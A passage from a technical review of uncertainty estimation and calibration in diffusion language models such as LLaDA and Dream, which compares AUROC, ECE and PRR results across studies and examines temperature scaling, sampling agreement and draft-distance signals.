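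A better ranking is a reason to prefer a diffusion model only if the model is about as accurate as the alternative. On SVAMP, where all three models answer about 85% of the problems correctly, LLaDA ranks its answers better than Qwen does and worse than Llama does.

### Does the score measure consistency?

Li and colleagues explain the pattern by LLaDA's access to the text on both sides of each token. In mathematics, a wrong intermediate result tends to conflict with other numbers in the solution, and the conflict should lower the score. A wrong fact can sit in a perfectly fluent sentence. On this account, the score tracks whether an answer is consistent with itself, which is a good guide to correctness on GSM8K and a poor one on TriviaQA. (The score is also badly calibrated, which is a separate matter.)

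To test the idea, they built pairs of texts that differ in one place. In the arithmetic pairs, a sum such as 23 + 45 ends in either 68 or 72. In the fact pairs, a correct answer to a trivia question is swapped for a wrong one, such as Boston for New Haven as the home of Yale. The score is the average probability of the tokens in the result or answer. With 500 pairs of each type, they found:

| Pairs | Model | Correct version | Wrong version | Gap in points | AUROC |
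|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | LLaDA | 98.7% | 73.1% | 25.6 | 0.996 |
| Arithmetic | Qwen2.5-7B | 97.8% | 57.3% | 40.5 | 1.000 |
| Facts | LLaDA | 88.8% | 86.6% | 2.2 | 0.571 |
| Facts | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 13.5% | 17.9 | 0.734 |

LLaDA's gap is much larger for bad arithmetic than for false facts, as the explanation predicts. But Qwen's gap is larger than LLaDA's for both types of error, so the probes cannot explain why LLaDA ranks its GSM8K answers better than Qwen does. Li and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of model detect local arithmetic errors, and they make no causal claim about the denoising process.

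Planted errors may be the wrong test for Qwen. With greedy decoding, Qwen always writes the most probable next token. If it writes 48 for 6 × 7, then 48 was the most probable continuation, and its recorded probability stays the same even if later lines conflict with it. LLaDA's re-reading pass includes those later lines, so it could lower the probability of 48. Two-way context has the best chance of helping in this case, but the probes do not test it because the model did not make the error in each pair itself.

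A test by Zhong and colleagues casts doubt on that advantage. LLaMA-3-8B reads only from left to right, yet its perplexity ranked LLaDA's GSM8K answers slightly better than LLaDA's own re-reading of all tokens did (AUROC 0.619 against 0.581). If access to later text were decisive, LLaDA should have ranked them better.

The second result comes from Li and colleagues' test of the score on a task in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The task requires working out the order of three objects from a list of clues. Answers must satisfy strict constraints, much as in mathematics, but the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.04, compared with 0.40 on GSM8K. Accuracy on the task was high, at 86.8%, which leaves fewer errors to detect, but SVAMP has about the same accuracy and a correlation of 0.18. "Consistency" would have to mean something narrower than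 logical fit, perhaps agreement between numbers.

The fact pairs also suggest why LLaDA does so badly on TriviaQA. Qwen predicts the answer before it appears in the input, and gives even correct answers an average probability of 31%. LLaDA already has the answer in its input and gives it nearly 90% whether it is right or wrong, as one would expect from a network that mostly copies visible tokens. LLaDA's scores therefore reflect little of the uncertainty in its predictions when it generated the answer.

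The commit-time probability is the fairer counterpart to a next-token probability, because the model assigns both before the token is visible. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' experiments, TriviaQA was among the datasets where the commit-time score performed best for both LLaDA-1.5 and Dream. The 0.533 in Li and colleagues' table is therefore evidence against scoring factual answers by re-reading them, but much weaker evidence against diffusion models as a source of confidence scores. Neither team compared a commit-time score with an autoregressive model's score for its own answers.

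### Two very different results for the same model

Zhong and colleagues also tested re-reading on LLaDA's GSM8K answers and found an average AUROC of about 0.64 with the last ten tokens and 0.58 with all tokens. Li and colleagues report 0.826 with all tokens, using the same model and nearly the same confidence score.

Zhong and colleagues in effect use a geometric mean, but this small difference in the formula is not the reason, since it lowered LLaDA's AUROC only from about 0.855 to 0.84 in Li and colleagues' tests. The two papers may also score different sets of tokens. Zhong and colleagues define their score on the prompt and answer together, so their all-token version may include the question, which would dilute the signal.

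A more important difference may be which answers are compared. Zhong and colleagues generated five answers to each question and describe the task as telling right from wrong among them. Li and colleagues generated one answer per question, so every comparison is between answers to different questions. The score can then rank answers well just by being higher on easy questions.

Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. Every answer to the easy question scores 0.99, and every answer to the hard one scores 0.95. Pooling equal numbers of answers to both gives an AUROC of 0.90. But among answers to the same question, the AUROC is 0.5, because right and wrong answers get the same score.

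Difficulty does not seem to explain everything, however. Li and colleagues sorted the GSM8K problems into four groups by the number of arithmetic operations in the reference solution. Within these groups, the correlation between confidence and correctness ranged from 0.34 to 0.50, close to the 0.40 for all problems. When they split the problems by difficulty into two parts, AUROC was 0.862 for the easier part and 0.777 for the harder one. Counting operations is a crude measure of difficulty, so some of the effect of difficulty surely remains within each group. But Yadav and colleagues also used one answer per question and got 0.681 for LLaDA, much closer to Zhong and colleagues' result.

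The remaining candidate is the quality of the decoding. Li and colleagues gave LLaDA 128 steps to fill up to 512 positions, or four per step. Zhong and colleagues always filled two per step, and their LLaDA solved about 79% of the GSM8K problems with 512 positions, against 62.9% in the other study. SVAMP offers a useful check, because Li and colleagues allowed only 256 positions there, which brings their decoder down to two per step as well. The results at matching lengths are:

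| Benchmark and length | Positions per step, Li / Zhong | Accuracy, Li / Zhong | AUROC, Li | AUROC, Zhong, all tokens | AUROC, Zhong, last ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 512 | 4 / 2 | 62.9% / 79.2% | 0.826 | 0.560 | 0.658 |
| MATH-500, 512 | 4 / 2 | 15.6% / 36.8% | 0.836 | 0.517 | 0.604 |
| SVAMP, 256 | 2 / 2 | 86.2% / 85.0% | 0.680 | 0.549 | 0.692 |

On the benchmark where the decoding speeds match, the accuracies also match, and the gap between the all-token AUROCs is 0.13, compared with 0.27 on GSM8K and 0.32 on MATH-500. This pattern is consistent with coarse decoding making errors easier to detect, but the comparison covers only three benchmarks, which also differ in other ways.

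A plausible reason, though untested, is that filling four positions at once adds a different kind of error. Tokens chosen independently of each other can conflict, producing a broken equation or a sentence that changes subject halfway. LLaDA should give these tokens low probabilities when it scores the finished text. A reasoning error carried consistently through to the end would not stand out in this way. If this explanation is right, LLaDA's high AUROC on GSM8K comes partly from detecting these conflicts, and filling fewer positions at a time would improve the answers but lower the AUROC.

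Diffusion models do produce incoherent errors. Guo and Tan had people label 200 faulty outputs from LLaDA and Dream. In 60% of LLaDA's and 44% of Dream's, part of the text had collapsed into residue or empty symbols that resemble language. In 38% of LLaDA's and 58% of Dream's, the text switched to an unrelated topic, such as a coding tutorial. Some outputs had both faults. The models were pre-trained and answered factual questions with one token per step, so the figures do not measure how much parallel decoding adds to these faults or how often they occur in mathematics.

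Even so, the additional errors cannot account for the whole difference on GSM8K. AUROC is an average over the wrong answers, where each counts for the share of right answers that score above it. Of the 37.1% of answers that were wrong in Li and colleagues' test, about 20.8 points, or 56%, correspond to the error rate with slower decoding. Suppose that these are as hard to detect as in Zhong and colleagues' test with all tokens, and that the score catches every additional error. AUROC would then be

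$$0.56 \times 0.56 + 0.44 \times 1 \approx 0.75,$$

still short of 0.826. Coarse decoding may also garble solutions that would have been wrong anyway, and comparing different questions probably contributes the rest. A low accuracy is not enough by itself. With only 128 positions, Zhong and colleagues' LLaDA solved 68% of the GSM8K problems, and AUROC with the last ten tokens was 0.633, no higher than with more room.

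Running LLaDA on the same GSM8K problems at one, two and four tokens per step, with several answers per problem, would separate the two effects. Until then, 0.826 is best read as a result for one decoder setting, and a user with a more careful decoder should expect a lower value.

### Autoregressive results on the same datasets

The diffusion scores in Vazhentsev and colleagues' study have no autoregressive counterpart there, but earlier work covers much of the same ground. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) tested dozens of confidence scores on two autoregressive models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. It uses seven of the eight datasets, all except SamSum, and Vazhentsev and colleagues took their prompts from the same project. Pooling all seven datasets and both models, the benchmark gives these PRRs by length of output:

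| Length in characters | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

For autoregressive models, sequence probability works well on short answers and weakens steadily as the text grows beyond a sentence or so. For diffusion models, the final-step version reaches a similar level only with Dream on MMLU (a PRR of 0.71). On TriviaQA, where answers are a few words long, its PRR is 0.05 for LLaDA-1.5 and 0.15 for Dream. The commit-time score reaches 0.43 for LLaDA-1.5 and 0.68 for Dream, much closer to what autoregressive models achieve on answers of that length.

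Probability-based scores rank summaries poorly for both kinds of model. Most of these scores had PRRs near or below zero on XSum in the LM-Polygraph benchmark, which tested autoregressive models, so the poor results for diffusion models on summaries are not evidence of a defect in diffusion.

These numbers don't compare the two kinds of model fairly. Mistral and Stable LM were base models, while the diffusion models were instruction-tuned, and tuning changes both the answers and their probabilities. The benchmark defines PRR over the whole rejection curve, whereas Vazhentsev and colleagues stop at half. The results by length also use AlignScore to measure quality on every task, while the diffusion study uses accuracy for MMLU and GSM8K and COMET for translation. Pooling datasets can itself raise PRR if one task has both better answers and higher probabilities than another. Dream and Qwen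 would be a much better comparison, since Dream started from Qwen's weights. Guo and Tan compared how often the two hallucinate, but not how well their confidence scores work.

Results for CoCoA, which combines an answer's uncertainty with its dissimilarity to other samples, allow a slightly closer comparison. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) reports CoCoA's PRR for the base version of Mistral 7B when the scored answer is the best of several samples. With sequence probability as the uncertainty measure, the PRR averages 0.56 over the seven shared datasets. For the diffusion models, CoCoA with final-step sequence probability averages 0.21 on LLaDA-1.5, 0.36 on Dream and 0.37 on ReFusion. Replacing the final-step probability with the random-masking likelihood raises these averages to 0.40, 0.48 and 0.40.

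Much of the apparent gap between the two kinds of model therefore comes from using the wrong probabilities for diffusion models. The rest is hard to interpret because small scoring choices can matter just as much. On Mistral's GSM8K answers, switching CoCoA's uncertainty measure from sequence probability to perplexity raised PRR from 0.56 to 0.93, even though the switch only removes the dependence on length.

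## Reading the scores as chances of being right

A score of 0.9 is calibrated if answers with that score are right nine times in ten. That score is low for LLaDA on GSM8K, where about four fifths of the answers Li and colleagues used for recalibration scored above 0.95. Yet the model solved only 62.9% of the problems. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 31.2%, compared with 11.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Resampling the problems gave a 95% interval of 16.2 to 22.7 points for the difference in ECE between LLaDA and Qwen.

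Most of the difference arises because LLaDA got more problems wrong, so the difference doesn't show that diffusion makes a model overconfident.

### How accuracy drives the error

The score is the mean token probability, which is about 0.9 or higher for almost any fluent text. If the score is too high in every bin, ECE equals the mean score minus accuracy, so adding accuracy to ECE gives the mean score, which is 94.1% for LLaDA and 91.5% for Qwen. LLaDA's mean score is 2.6 points higher than Qwen's and its accuracy is 16.9 points lower, which together account for the 19.5-point gap in ECE.

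This calculation works only if the score is too high throughout its range. Li and colleagues recomputed ECE with 10, 15 and 30 bins of equal width and with 15 bins holding equal numbers of answers, and got 31.2% and 11.7% every time. If the score had been too low in part of the range, changing the bins would probably have cancelled some of the errors and changed the result. Another check comes from the scores from LLaDA's denoising record, which average about 0.999 and have an ECE of 37.0% or 37.1%, almost exactly LLaDA's error rate.

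The same sum for the other benchmarks gives these figures, in percent:

| Benchmark | LLaDA, ECE | LLaDA, accuracy + ECE | Qwen, ECE | Qwen, accuracy + ECE | Llama, ECE | Llama, accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2 | 94.1 | 11.7 | 91.5 | 9.0 | 91.2 |
| SVAMP | 10.8 | 97.0 | 10.2 | 93.3 | 7.1 | 91.4 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 89.1 | 49.6 | 96.4 | 33.9 | 90.7 |
| GSM-Hard | 68.2 | 93.0 | 41.9 | 94.3 | 57.8 | 89.9 |
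| TriviaQA | 56.0 | 99.4 | 30.3 | 88.1 | 13.1 | 86.6 |

ECE ranges from 7.1% to 73.5%, while the sum of accuracy and ECE stays between 86.6% and 99.4%. This sum overstates the mean confidence if a score is too low in some bins. On MATH-500 and GSM-Hard, LLaDA was probably no more confident than Qwen, and its ECE is higher because it solved far fewer problems. The exception is TriviaQA, where LLaDA seems to have been about 11 points more confident.

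Qwen's ECE on its own answers also depends on its accuracy. In the longest third of its GSM8K solutions, Qwen was right 62.9% of the time, the same as LLaDA's overall accuracy, and its ECE was 28.4%. In the shortest third, it was right 91.4% of the time and its ECE was 0.8%. Qwen looks almost perfectly calibrated on short solutions because it gives nearly every solution about the same score, which happens to match its accuracy on the short ones.

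Harder problems make LLaDA's calibration worse for the same reason. These are the results for GSM8K problems grouped by the number of arithmetic operations in the reference solution:

| Operations | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 72.4% | 21.8% | 94.2% |
| 5–7 | 66.7% | 28.1% | 94.8% |
| 8–10 | 59.4% | 34.1% | 93.5% |
| 11 or more | 52.0% | 41.7% | 93.7% |

Accuracy falls by 20 points, but mean confidence falls by only half a point. This also happens outside diffusion models. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercial language models are more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones.

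### Is diffusion more overconfident at all?

Yadav and colleagues' study of noisy prompts compared LLaDA with LLaMA-3-8B and found nearly equal ECEs on GSM8K, 0.351 for LLaDA and 0.362 for LLaMA-3. LLaDA was much more confident, with a mean score of 0.976 against 0.821, but it also solved more of the problems, 62.5% against 46%. On TriviaQA, LLaDA was more confident and less accurate, and its ECE was 0.814 against 0.292 for LLaMA-3. The results for Dream are unusable because ECE can never be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. On GSM8K, Dream's mean score was 0.983 and its accuracy 19%, a gap of about 0.79, yet the reported ECE is 0.183.

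The tests with corrupted prompts are a better argument for a diffusion-specific problem. At the highest noise level, the diffusion models' mean confidence stayed at 0.93 or above while their accuracy collapsed, whereas the autoregressive models' confidence fell along with their accuracy. However, the diffusion score came from one pass over the finished text, so it has the same bias towards visible tokens as re-reading.

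Commit-time scores avoid that weakness, but they can be just as overconfident. *Unsure but Certain* used Yadav and colleagues' geometric mean of commit-time probabilities, which had an ECE of 0.610 on misspelt problems. Accuracy on those problems was 0.372, so the average score must have been close to 0.98. Scores from predictions at masked positions can be poorly calibrated in other uses too. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) used LLaDA to assign labels to texts, and the raw scores typically had an ECE between 0.4 and 0.7.

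Instruction tuning is another possible cause, since all the models in these two comparisons had gone through it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that it harms calibration, and that models assign up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, report that base models, which lack this tuning, are remarkably well calibrated in question answering on a different kind of score. That score is computed by sampling answers and comparing their meanings.

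The average of a model's token probabilities is not the chance that its answer is right, even if each probability is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model writes a 100-token solution and gives each token a probability of 0.95, and that in such situations 95% of its token predictions match the real text. Those probabilities are calibrated for predicting the wording, but one wrong digit can spoil the solution even if the other 99 tokens are fine. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives about 0.006, which is far too low as the chance of solving a routine problem.

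The choice of formula can therefore change ECE a lot. For Qwen on GSM8K, ECE was 0.12 with the mean, 0.10 with the geometric mean and 0.52 with the lowest token probability.

### Temperature scaling

Since the scores are on the wrong scale, the obvious remedy is to rescale them. Temperature scaling does this with one number $T$:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{T}\right), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

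where $\sigma$ is the inverse of the logit. With $T = 3$, scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 become 0.82, 0.73 and 0.68. Dividing by a positive number never changes which of two log-odds is larger, so the order of the answers stays the same, and with it AUROC and PRR. A user who only wants to discard the most doubtful answers gains nothing.

Li and colleagues chose $T$ on 30% of each benchmark by minimising the likelihood loss for right and wrong, and tested it on the other 70%. The last column of this table gives the ECE that a constant score of 0.5 would have, based on LLaDA's accuracy on the full benchmark:

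| Benchmark | Original ECE | After scaling | Constant score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.0% | 12.1% | 12.9% |
| MATH-500 | 73.7% | 42.5% | 34.4% |
| GSM-Hard | 67.6% | 33.2% | 25.2% |
| TriviaQA | 56.0% | 38.9% | 6.6% |

On GSM8K, ECE falls by 61%, but only to barely below the ECE of a constant confidence score. On the other three benchmarks, the constant score has the lower ECE.

Temperature scaling can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it, because dividing positive log-odds by $T$ never makes them negative. No temperature can therefore turn a score of 0.9 into 0.156, LLaDA's accuracy on MATH-500. If all the scores on that benchmark start above 0.5, ECE can't fall below about 34%. Adding a constant to the log-odds would remove this limit and still preserve the order of the scores.

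That doesn't explain TriviaQA, where LLaDA was right 43.4% of the time and a very high temperature would have brought ECE down to nearly 7%. The cause is probably a ceiling on $T$. In a variant with separate temperatures for five groups of GSM8K answers, the temperature for the lowest-scoring group is exactly 10, which looks like the top of the search range. At $T = 10$, a score of 0.95 falls to 0.57, but a score of 0.999999 falls only to 0.80, and LLaDA's scores on TriviaQA are extremely close to 1. On the full sets of MATH-500, GSM-Hard and TriviaQA, the five-temperature variant also gave exactly the same ECE as a single temperature, as would happen if every fitted temperature had hit the same ceiling.

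On GSM8K, the five temperatures lower held-out ECE slightly, to 10.1%. The fitted formula converts a score of 0.9 into an estimated chance of being right of 0.55 for LLaDA and 0.79 for Qwen. LLaDA's true chance may be even lower, because 0.9 falls in the group whose temperature is 10.

Qwen's scores are much easier to repair. A single temperature reduced its ECE from 11.7% to 2.3%. But the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), shows how little this achieves. It also rewards good ranking, and lower is better:

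| Model | Original | After scaling | Constant equal to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0.299 | 0.212 | 0.233 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.172 | 0.158 | 0.161 |

Before scaling, both scores do worse than assigning every answer the model's overall accuracy. After scaling, LLaDA's score clearly beats that constant, while Qwen's barely does. LLaDA's score is therefore more useful after scaling, even though its ECE remains higher.

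More flexible methods can move scores to any level. Li and colleagues tried histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy in its bin, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function. Both brought ECE on GSM8K to roughly zero with little change in AUROC. The starting values match those for the full test set, so they seem to have fitted and tested the methods on the same problems. In that case, an ECE near zero was almost guaranteed.

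Scores from LLaDA's relatives also need correction. On 200 GSM8K problems, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 70.0% to 38.3% for the small version of LLaDA2.0 and from 48.1% to 28.9% for a fine-tuned LLaDA. An overconfident score can have an ECE of 70% only if the model gets at least 70% of the problems wrong, so these figures again reflect accuracy as much as confidence.

### When the questions change

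A temperature encodes how often the model was right on the questions used to fit it. To see what happens when that changes, Li and colleagues split GSM8K into easier and harder problems, fitted the temperature on one part and applied it to the other:

| Model | Fitted on | Used on | Original ECE | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Easier | Harder | 37.4% | 17.5% |
| LLaDA | Harder | Easier | 25.6% | 18.0% |
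| Qwen2.5-7B | Easier | Harder | 18.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harder | Easier | 5.5% | 12.2% |

LLaDA was so poorly calibrated at first that even a temperature fitted on problems of a different difficulty helped. Qwen was nearly calibrated on the easier problems, and a temperature fitted on the harder ones more than doubled its ECE there, presumably by pushing the scores too low. Using five temperatures instead of one lowered LLaDA's ECE somewhat, to 13.5% and 15.8% in the two directions of transfer between easier and harder problems, but raised Qwen's ECE on the easier problems further, to 13.8%.

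A temperature fitted on one benchmark also works on another when the model's accuracy is similar on both. Qwen solves 79.8% of GSM8K and 83.1% of SVAMP, and the temperature fitted on GSM8K lowered ECE on SVAMP from 10.2% to 2.9%. On GSM-Hard, where Qwen solves 52.4%, the same temperature left an ECE of 31.6%. Recalibrating a score therefore requires questions with known answers that are about as hard as the ones in actual use, and it is hard to tell from the score alone when those have become harder.

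LLaDA's mean confidence exceeded its accuracy on three tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Confidence was 98.7% and accuracy 86.8% on ordering three objects, 97.1% and 68.4% on working out dates, and 97.8% and 0% on evaluating logical expressions. The expressions are either true or false, so guessing should get about half of them right, and a result of 0% suggests that the grading software failed to recognise the answers. That problem doesn't explain the date task, where confidence was 29 points too high and its correlation with correctness was only 0.02. Rescaling could correct the average confidence on that task, but the scores would still barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

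### Scores stretched to fill the range

Vazhentsev and colleagues report much lower ECEs for LLaDA-1.5, averaging 0.14 for the commit-time score and 0.19 for the final-step sequence probability. On GSM8K, the commit-time score had an ECE of 0.02. These ECEs are not comparable with the ones above, because the researchers first rescaled the scores on each test set so that the least certain answer got 0 and the most certain got 1.

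The ten answers from the first section had scores from 0.90 to 0.99, four were right, and ECE was 0.545. Stretching turns 0.90 into 0, 0.95 into 0.56 and 0.99 into 1. ECE drops to 0.23, although the model and the ranking of its answers are unchanged. If the lowest score, which belongs to a wrong answer, were 0.50 instead of 0.90, the other nine stretched scores would all lie between 0.84 and 1, and ECE would nearly double to 0.45.

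A stretched score has no fixed meaning for a single answer. A user with one output has no minimum or maximum to stretch it by, and adding an extreme answer to a batch changes all the other scores. The test checks whether the spread of uncertainty over a dataset lines up with quality, which is reasonable when comparing methods whose raw outputs aren't probabilities. But it can penalise a method that ranks answers well. Kernel language entropy ranked LLaDA-1.5's answers slightly better than the commit-time score did, but had an ECE of 0.26.

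### Calibrating while writing or training

Work on diffusion decoding sometimes uses "calibration" to mean something other than the match between confidence and accuracy. *Improving the Throughput of Diffusion-based Large Language Models* (Shen, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean adjusting block size, step size and thresholds to the model's confidence, which made text generation 1.1 to 2.28 times faster. Other methods try to make the token probabilities more trustworthy, mainly so that the decoder makes better choices.

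*DecoCal* (Xu, Zhang and Wan, 2026) keeps a running distribution for each position. At every step it mixes in the new prediction, with more weight the more it differs from the running distribution. It commits a token when the token's running probability reaches 0.9 and the current prediction agrees on the token. Suppose a token's running probability is 0.60, its probability in the new prediction is 0.95, and only one other token is possible. The updated running probability is 0.89, so DecoCal waits, whereas an ordinary threshold decoder would commit. DecoCal can also re-mask a committed token, at most once, if the model's support for it drops.

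Accuracy improved on all five benchmarks for both models tested, from 59.0% to 63.0% on GSM8K for LLaDA-1.5 and from 36.0% to 60.1% for Dream. LLaDA-1.5 had to write in a single long block, where the usual confidence order works poorly, so some of its gain may come from repairing a weak baseline. The evidence on calibration is thinner. Xu and colleagues recorded the token probabilities for 200 GSM8K solutions and computed ECE for four ways of summarising them:

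| Decoder | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.165 | 0.548 | 0.340 | 0.382 |
| DecoCal | 0.252 | 0.328 | 0.305 | 0.216 |

With DecoCal, three of the four scores improve and one gets worse. The largest improvement, in the mean probability, is hard to believe. The highest probability in a long solution is nearly always close to 1, so its ECE of 0.340 should equal the error rate. A mean probability that is too high can't have an ECE above the error rate. For its ECE to be 0.548, the mean would have to be far too low, at about 0.1, which is implausible for text made of the model's own top choices. The drop in the highest probability's ECE from 0.340 to 0.305 may only mean that DecoCal solved more problems. The results support using DecoCal to write better answers, but they don't establish that it makes a sequence score better calibrated.

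Asada and Miwa (2026), in *Principled Self-Correction in Discrete Diffusion*, change the training instead. The model fills in a masked text, they re-mask part of its prediction, and the model learns to recover the original text from its own flawed output. They credit this with "better-calibrated uncertainty estimates", but their main experiments measure text quality and accuracy, not ECE. On GSM8K, the new training raised accuracy from 46.9% to 52.8%, and to 57.3% with a decoder that re-masks uncertain tokens.

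That decoder provides some indirect evidence. If the new training makes token uncertainty more informative, a decoder that relies on uncertainty should help the newly trained model more than the ordinary one. On XSum summaries, switching from random re-masking to the uncertainty-guided decoder raised an automatic rating of faithfulness by 21.8 points with the new training and 16.4 without it. For consistency in writing questions about a passage, the gains were 22.1 and 11.4 points. On GSM8K, however, the gain was smaller with the new training (4.5 points) than without it (6.7). At best, these results suggest that the new training helps the model rank tokens within a text and so find the weak ones. They don't show whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right.

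Jiang and Park (2026) try to calibrate the sequence score in *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*. Their method makes several copies of the model whose weights vary slightly around the released ones. The size of the changes depends partly on how sharply the model's predictions respond to them. At each step, the method averages the copies' probabilities and fills the positions where the average has the lowest entropy. Averaging lowers the confidence of predictions that depend on the exact weights. For example, if three copies give a token probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, the average is 0.88.

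They take the geometric mean of the averaged probabilities at commitment, once over the whole output and once over the final answer, and compare each with whether the task succeeded. They report a lower sequence-level ECE than with common decoders, at equal or better accuracy, on programming, mathematics, planning and molecule design. Copies fitted on one programming dataset also reduced ECE on another without refitting, whereas ordinary temperature scaling might have needed new labelled examples. But averaging tends to lower an overconfident model's scores, so a smaller ECE doesn't necessarily mean that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones better. Every denoising step also requires a pass through each copy as well as the original, which loses some of the speed gained from parallel decoding.

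## Signals that do not rely on sequence probability

A user can also judge an answer without using the probability of its words, either by running the model several times and checking whether the answers agree, or by tracking how the answer develops during a single run. The commit-time score is the baseline for both methods. It requires no computation beyond generating the answer, so another method must outperform it by enough to justify any extra computation.

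### Agreement among repeated samples

If a model has learned the answer to a question, repeated runs should mostly give that answer, though the wording may differ. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning, using a second model to check whether two answers imply each other. It then takes the entropy of the groups' shares of the samples. Suppose 12 of 16 runs give the Black Sea as the sea the Danube flows into, three give the Mediterranean and one gives the Caspian. The entropy is 0.70, and it would be 0 if all 16 agreed. This version counts answers, so it needs no sequence probabilities.

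Kernel language entropy allows degrees of similarity instead of sharp groups. It puts the similarities between all pairs of answers into a matrix, scales the matrix so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, and computes

$$-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i.$$

For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. Their entropy is 0.69 for unrelated answers, 0.33 for answers with a similarity of 0.8, and 0 for identical answers.

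In the tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues, kernel language entropy beat the commit-time score by 0.03 in mean PRR on LLaDA-1.5 and by 0.09 on Dream. On Dream, the whole advantage came from GSM8K (0.60 against 0.39) and the two summarization datasets, where the commit-time score is nearly useless. The two scores were level on TriviaQA. On LLaDA-1.5, kernel language entropy was ahead on TriviaQA (0.60 against 0.43) but behind on GSM8K (0.17 against 0.30).

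The low GSM8K result may come from how the answers were compared. A model that compares texts may rate two long solutions as nearly the same even when their totals differ. EigenScore, which measures how far apart the samples lie in the model's internal representations, reached 0.45 on the same task, so the samples did differ in an informative way.

Sampling takes a lot of compute because the model must generate every extra answer in full. For LLaDA-1.5, kernel language entropy added about 95 trillion arithmetic operations per TriviaQA question and 1,870 trillion per GSM8K problem.

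Agreement works about as well for diffusion as for autoregressive models. Park and Cho, in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, computed semantic entropy from 16 samples for LLaDA and for LLaMA 3 8B, each on its own answers. These are the AUROCs with ordinary sampling and with a method that steers the samples apart:

| Dataset | LLaMA 3, ordinary | LLaDA, ordinary | LLaMA 3, steered | LLaDA, steered |
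|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Steering lowers the probability of tokens that would bring a new answer close in meaning to an earlier one, so sixteen samples cover more distinct answers. To undo the resulting bias, Park and Cho weight each answer by the ratio of its probability without steering to its probability with steering, which makes the method rely on sequence probabilities again. The samples must also be generated one after another, since each depends on the earlier ones. Doubling the sampling temperature takes less computation and gets part of the benefit. It raised LLaDA's AUROC on all four datasets by 0.01 to 0.04, though differences of that size are within the noise.

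Disagreement between a model's answers doesn't always mean that the model is ignorant. Park and Cho give the example of asking for one way to measure the Hubble constant, the expansion rate of the universe. Several methods are correct, so a well-informed model can give a different answer each time.

### Watching one answer take shape

A threshold decoder takes more steps when token probabilities are low. The number of steps alone had a mean PRR of 0.21 on LLaDA-1.5 and 0.26 on Dream. It is a crude summary of the token probabilities that also depends on the length of the answer. With a fixed number of tokens per step, the step count would depend only on length.

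Vazhentsev and colleagues also counted how often the top token at a position changed from one step to the next. This did worse, at 0.17 and 0.15, probably in part because the count ignores meaning. In the Danube sentence, a change from "drains" to "flows" counts as much as a change from "Caspian" to "Black".

Their next signal compares meanings. At each step, the software fills every remaining blank with its top token, which gives a complete draft $\tilde{y}_t$. A small language model then rates how similar the draft is to the final answer $y$. With $D$ for their dissimilarity, from 0 to 1, the average over the $T$ steps is

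$$\text{draft distance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D(\tilde{y}_t, y).$$

If the first draft names the Caspian Sea and the later ones name the Black Sea, the distances might be 0.6, 0.1 and 0, which average 0.23. A run that named the Black Sea from the start would score close to 0.

Draft distance had a mean PRR of 0.20 on LLaDA-1.5, 0.36 on Dream, 0.15 on ReFusion and 0.16 on DiffusionGemma, below the commit-time score on all four models. On GSM8K it was close to useless, with PRRs between −0.09 and 0.09. Early drafts of a long solution are probably poor whether or not the final solution is correct, and the similarity score may hardly change when a number does.

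The drafts from one run can't simply replace repeated samples either. Kernel language entropy computed on them had a mean PRR of −0.06 on LLaDA-1.5 and 0.18 on Dream. Each draft builds on tokens from earlier steps, so agreement among drafts is much weaker evidence than agreement among separate runs.

### A theorem about draft distance

Vazhentsev and colleagues support draft distance with a theorem that links it to the training loss $\mathcal{L}$:

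$$\mathbb{E}[\text{draft distance}] \le \mathcal{L}.$$

The theorem assumes that the model's probabilities are exactly right for every partly masked text, that $D$ is 1 when two texts differ in meaning and 0 otherwise, and that each draft is the most probable completion of the text so far.

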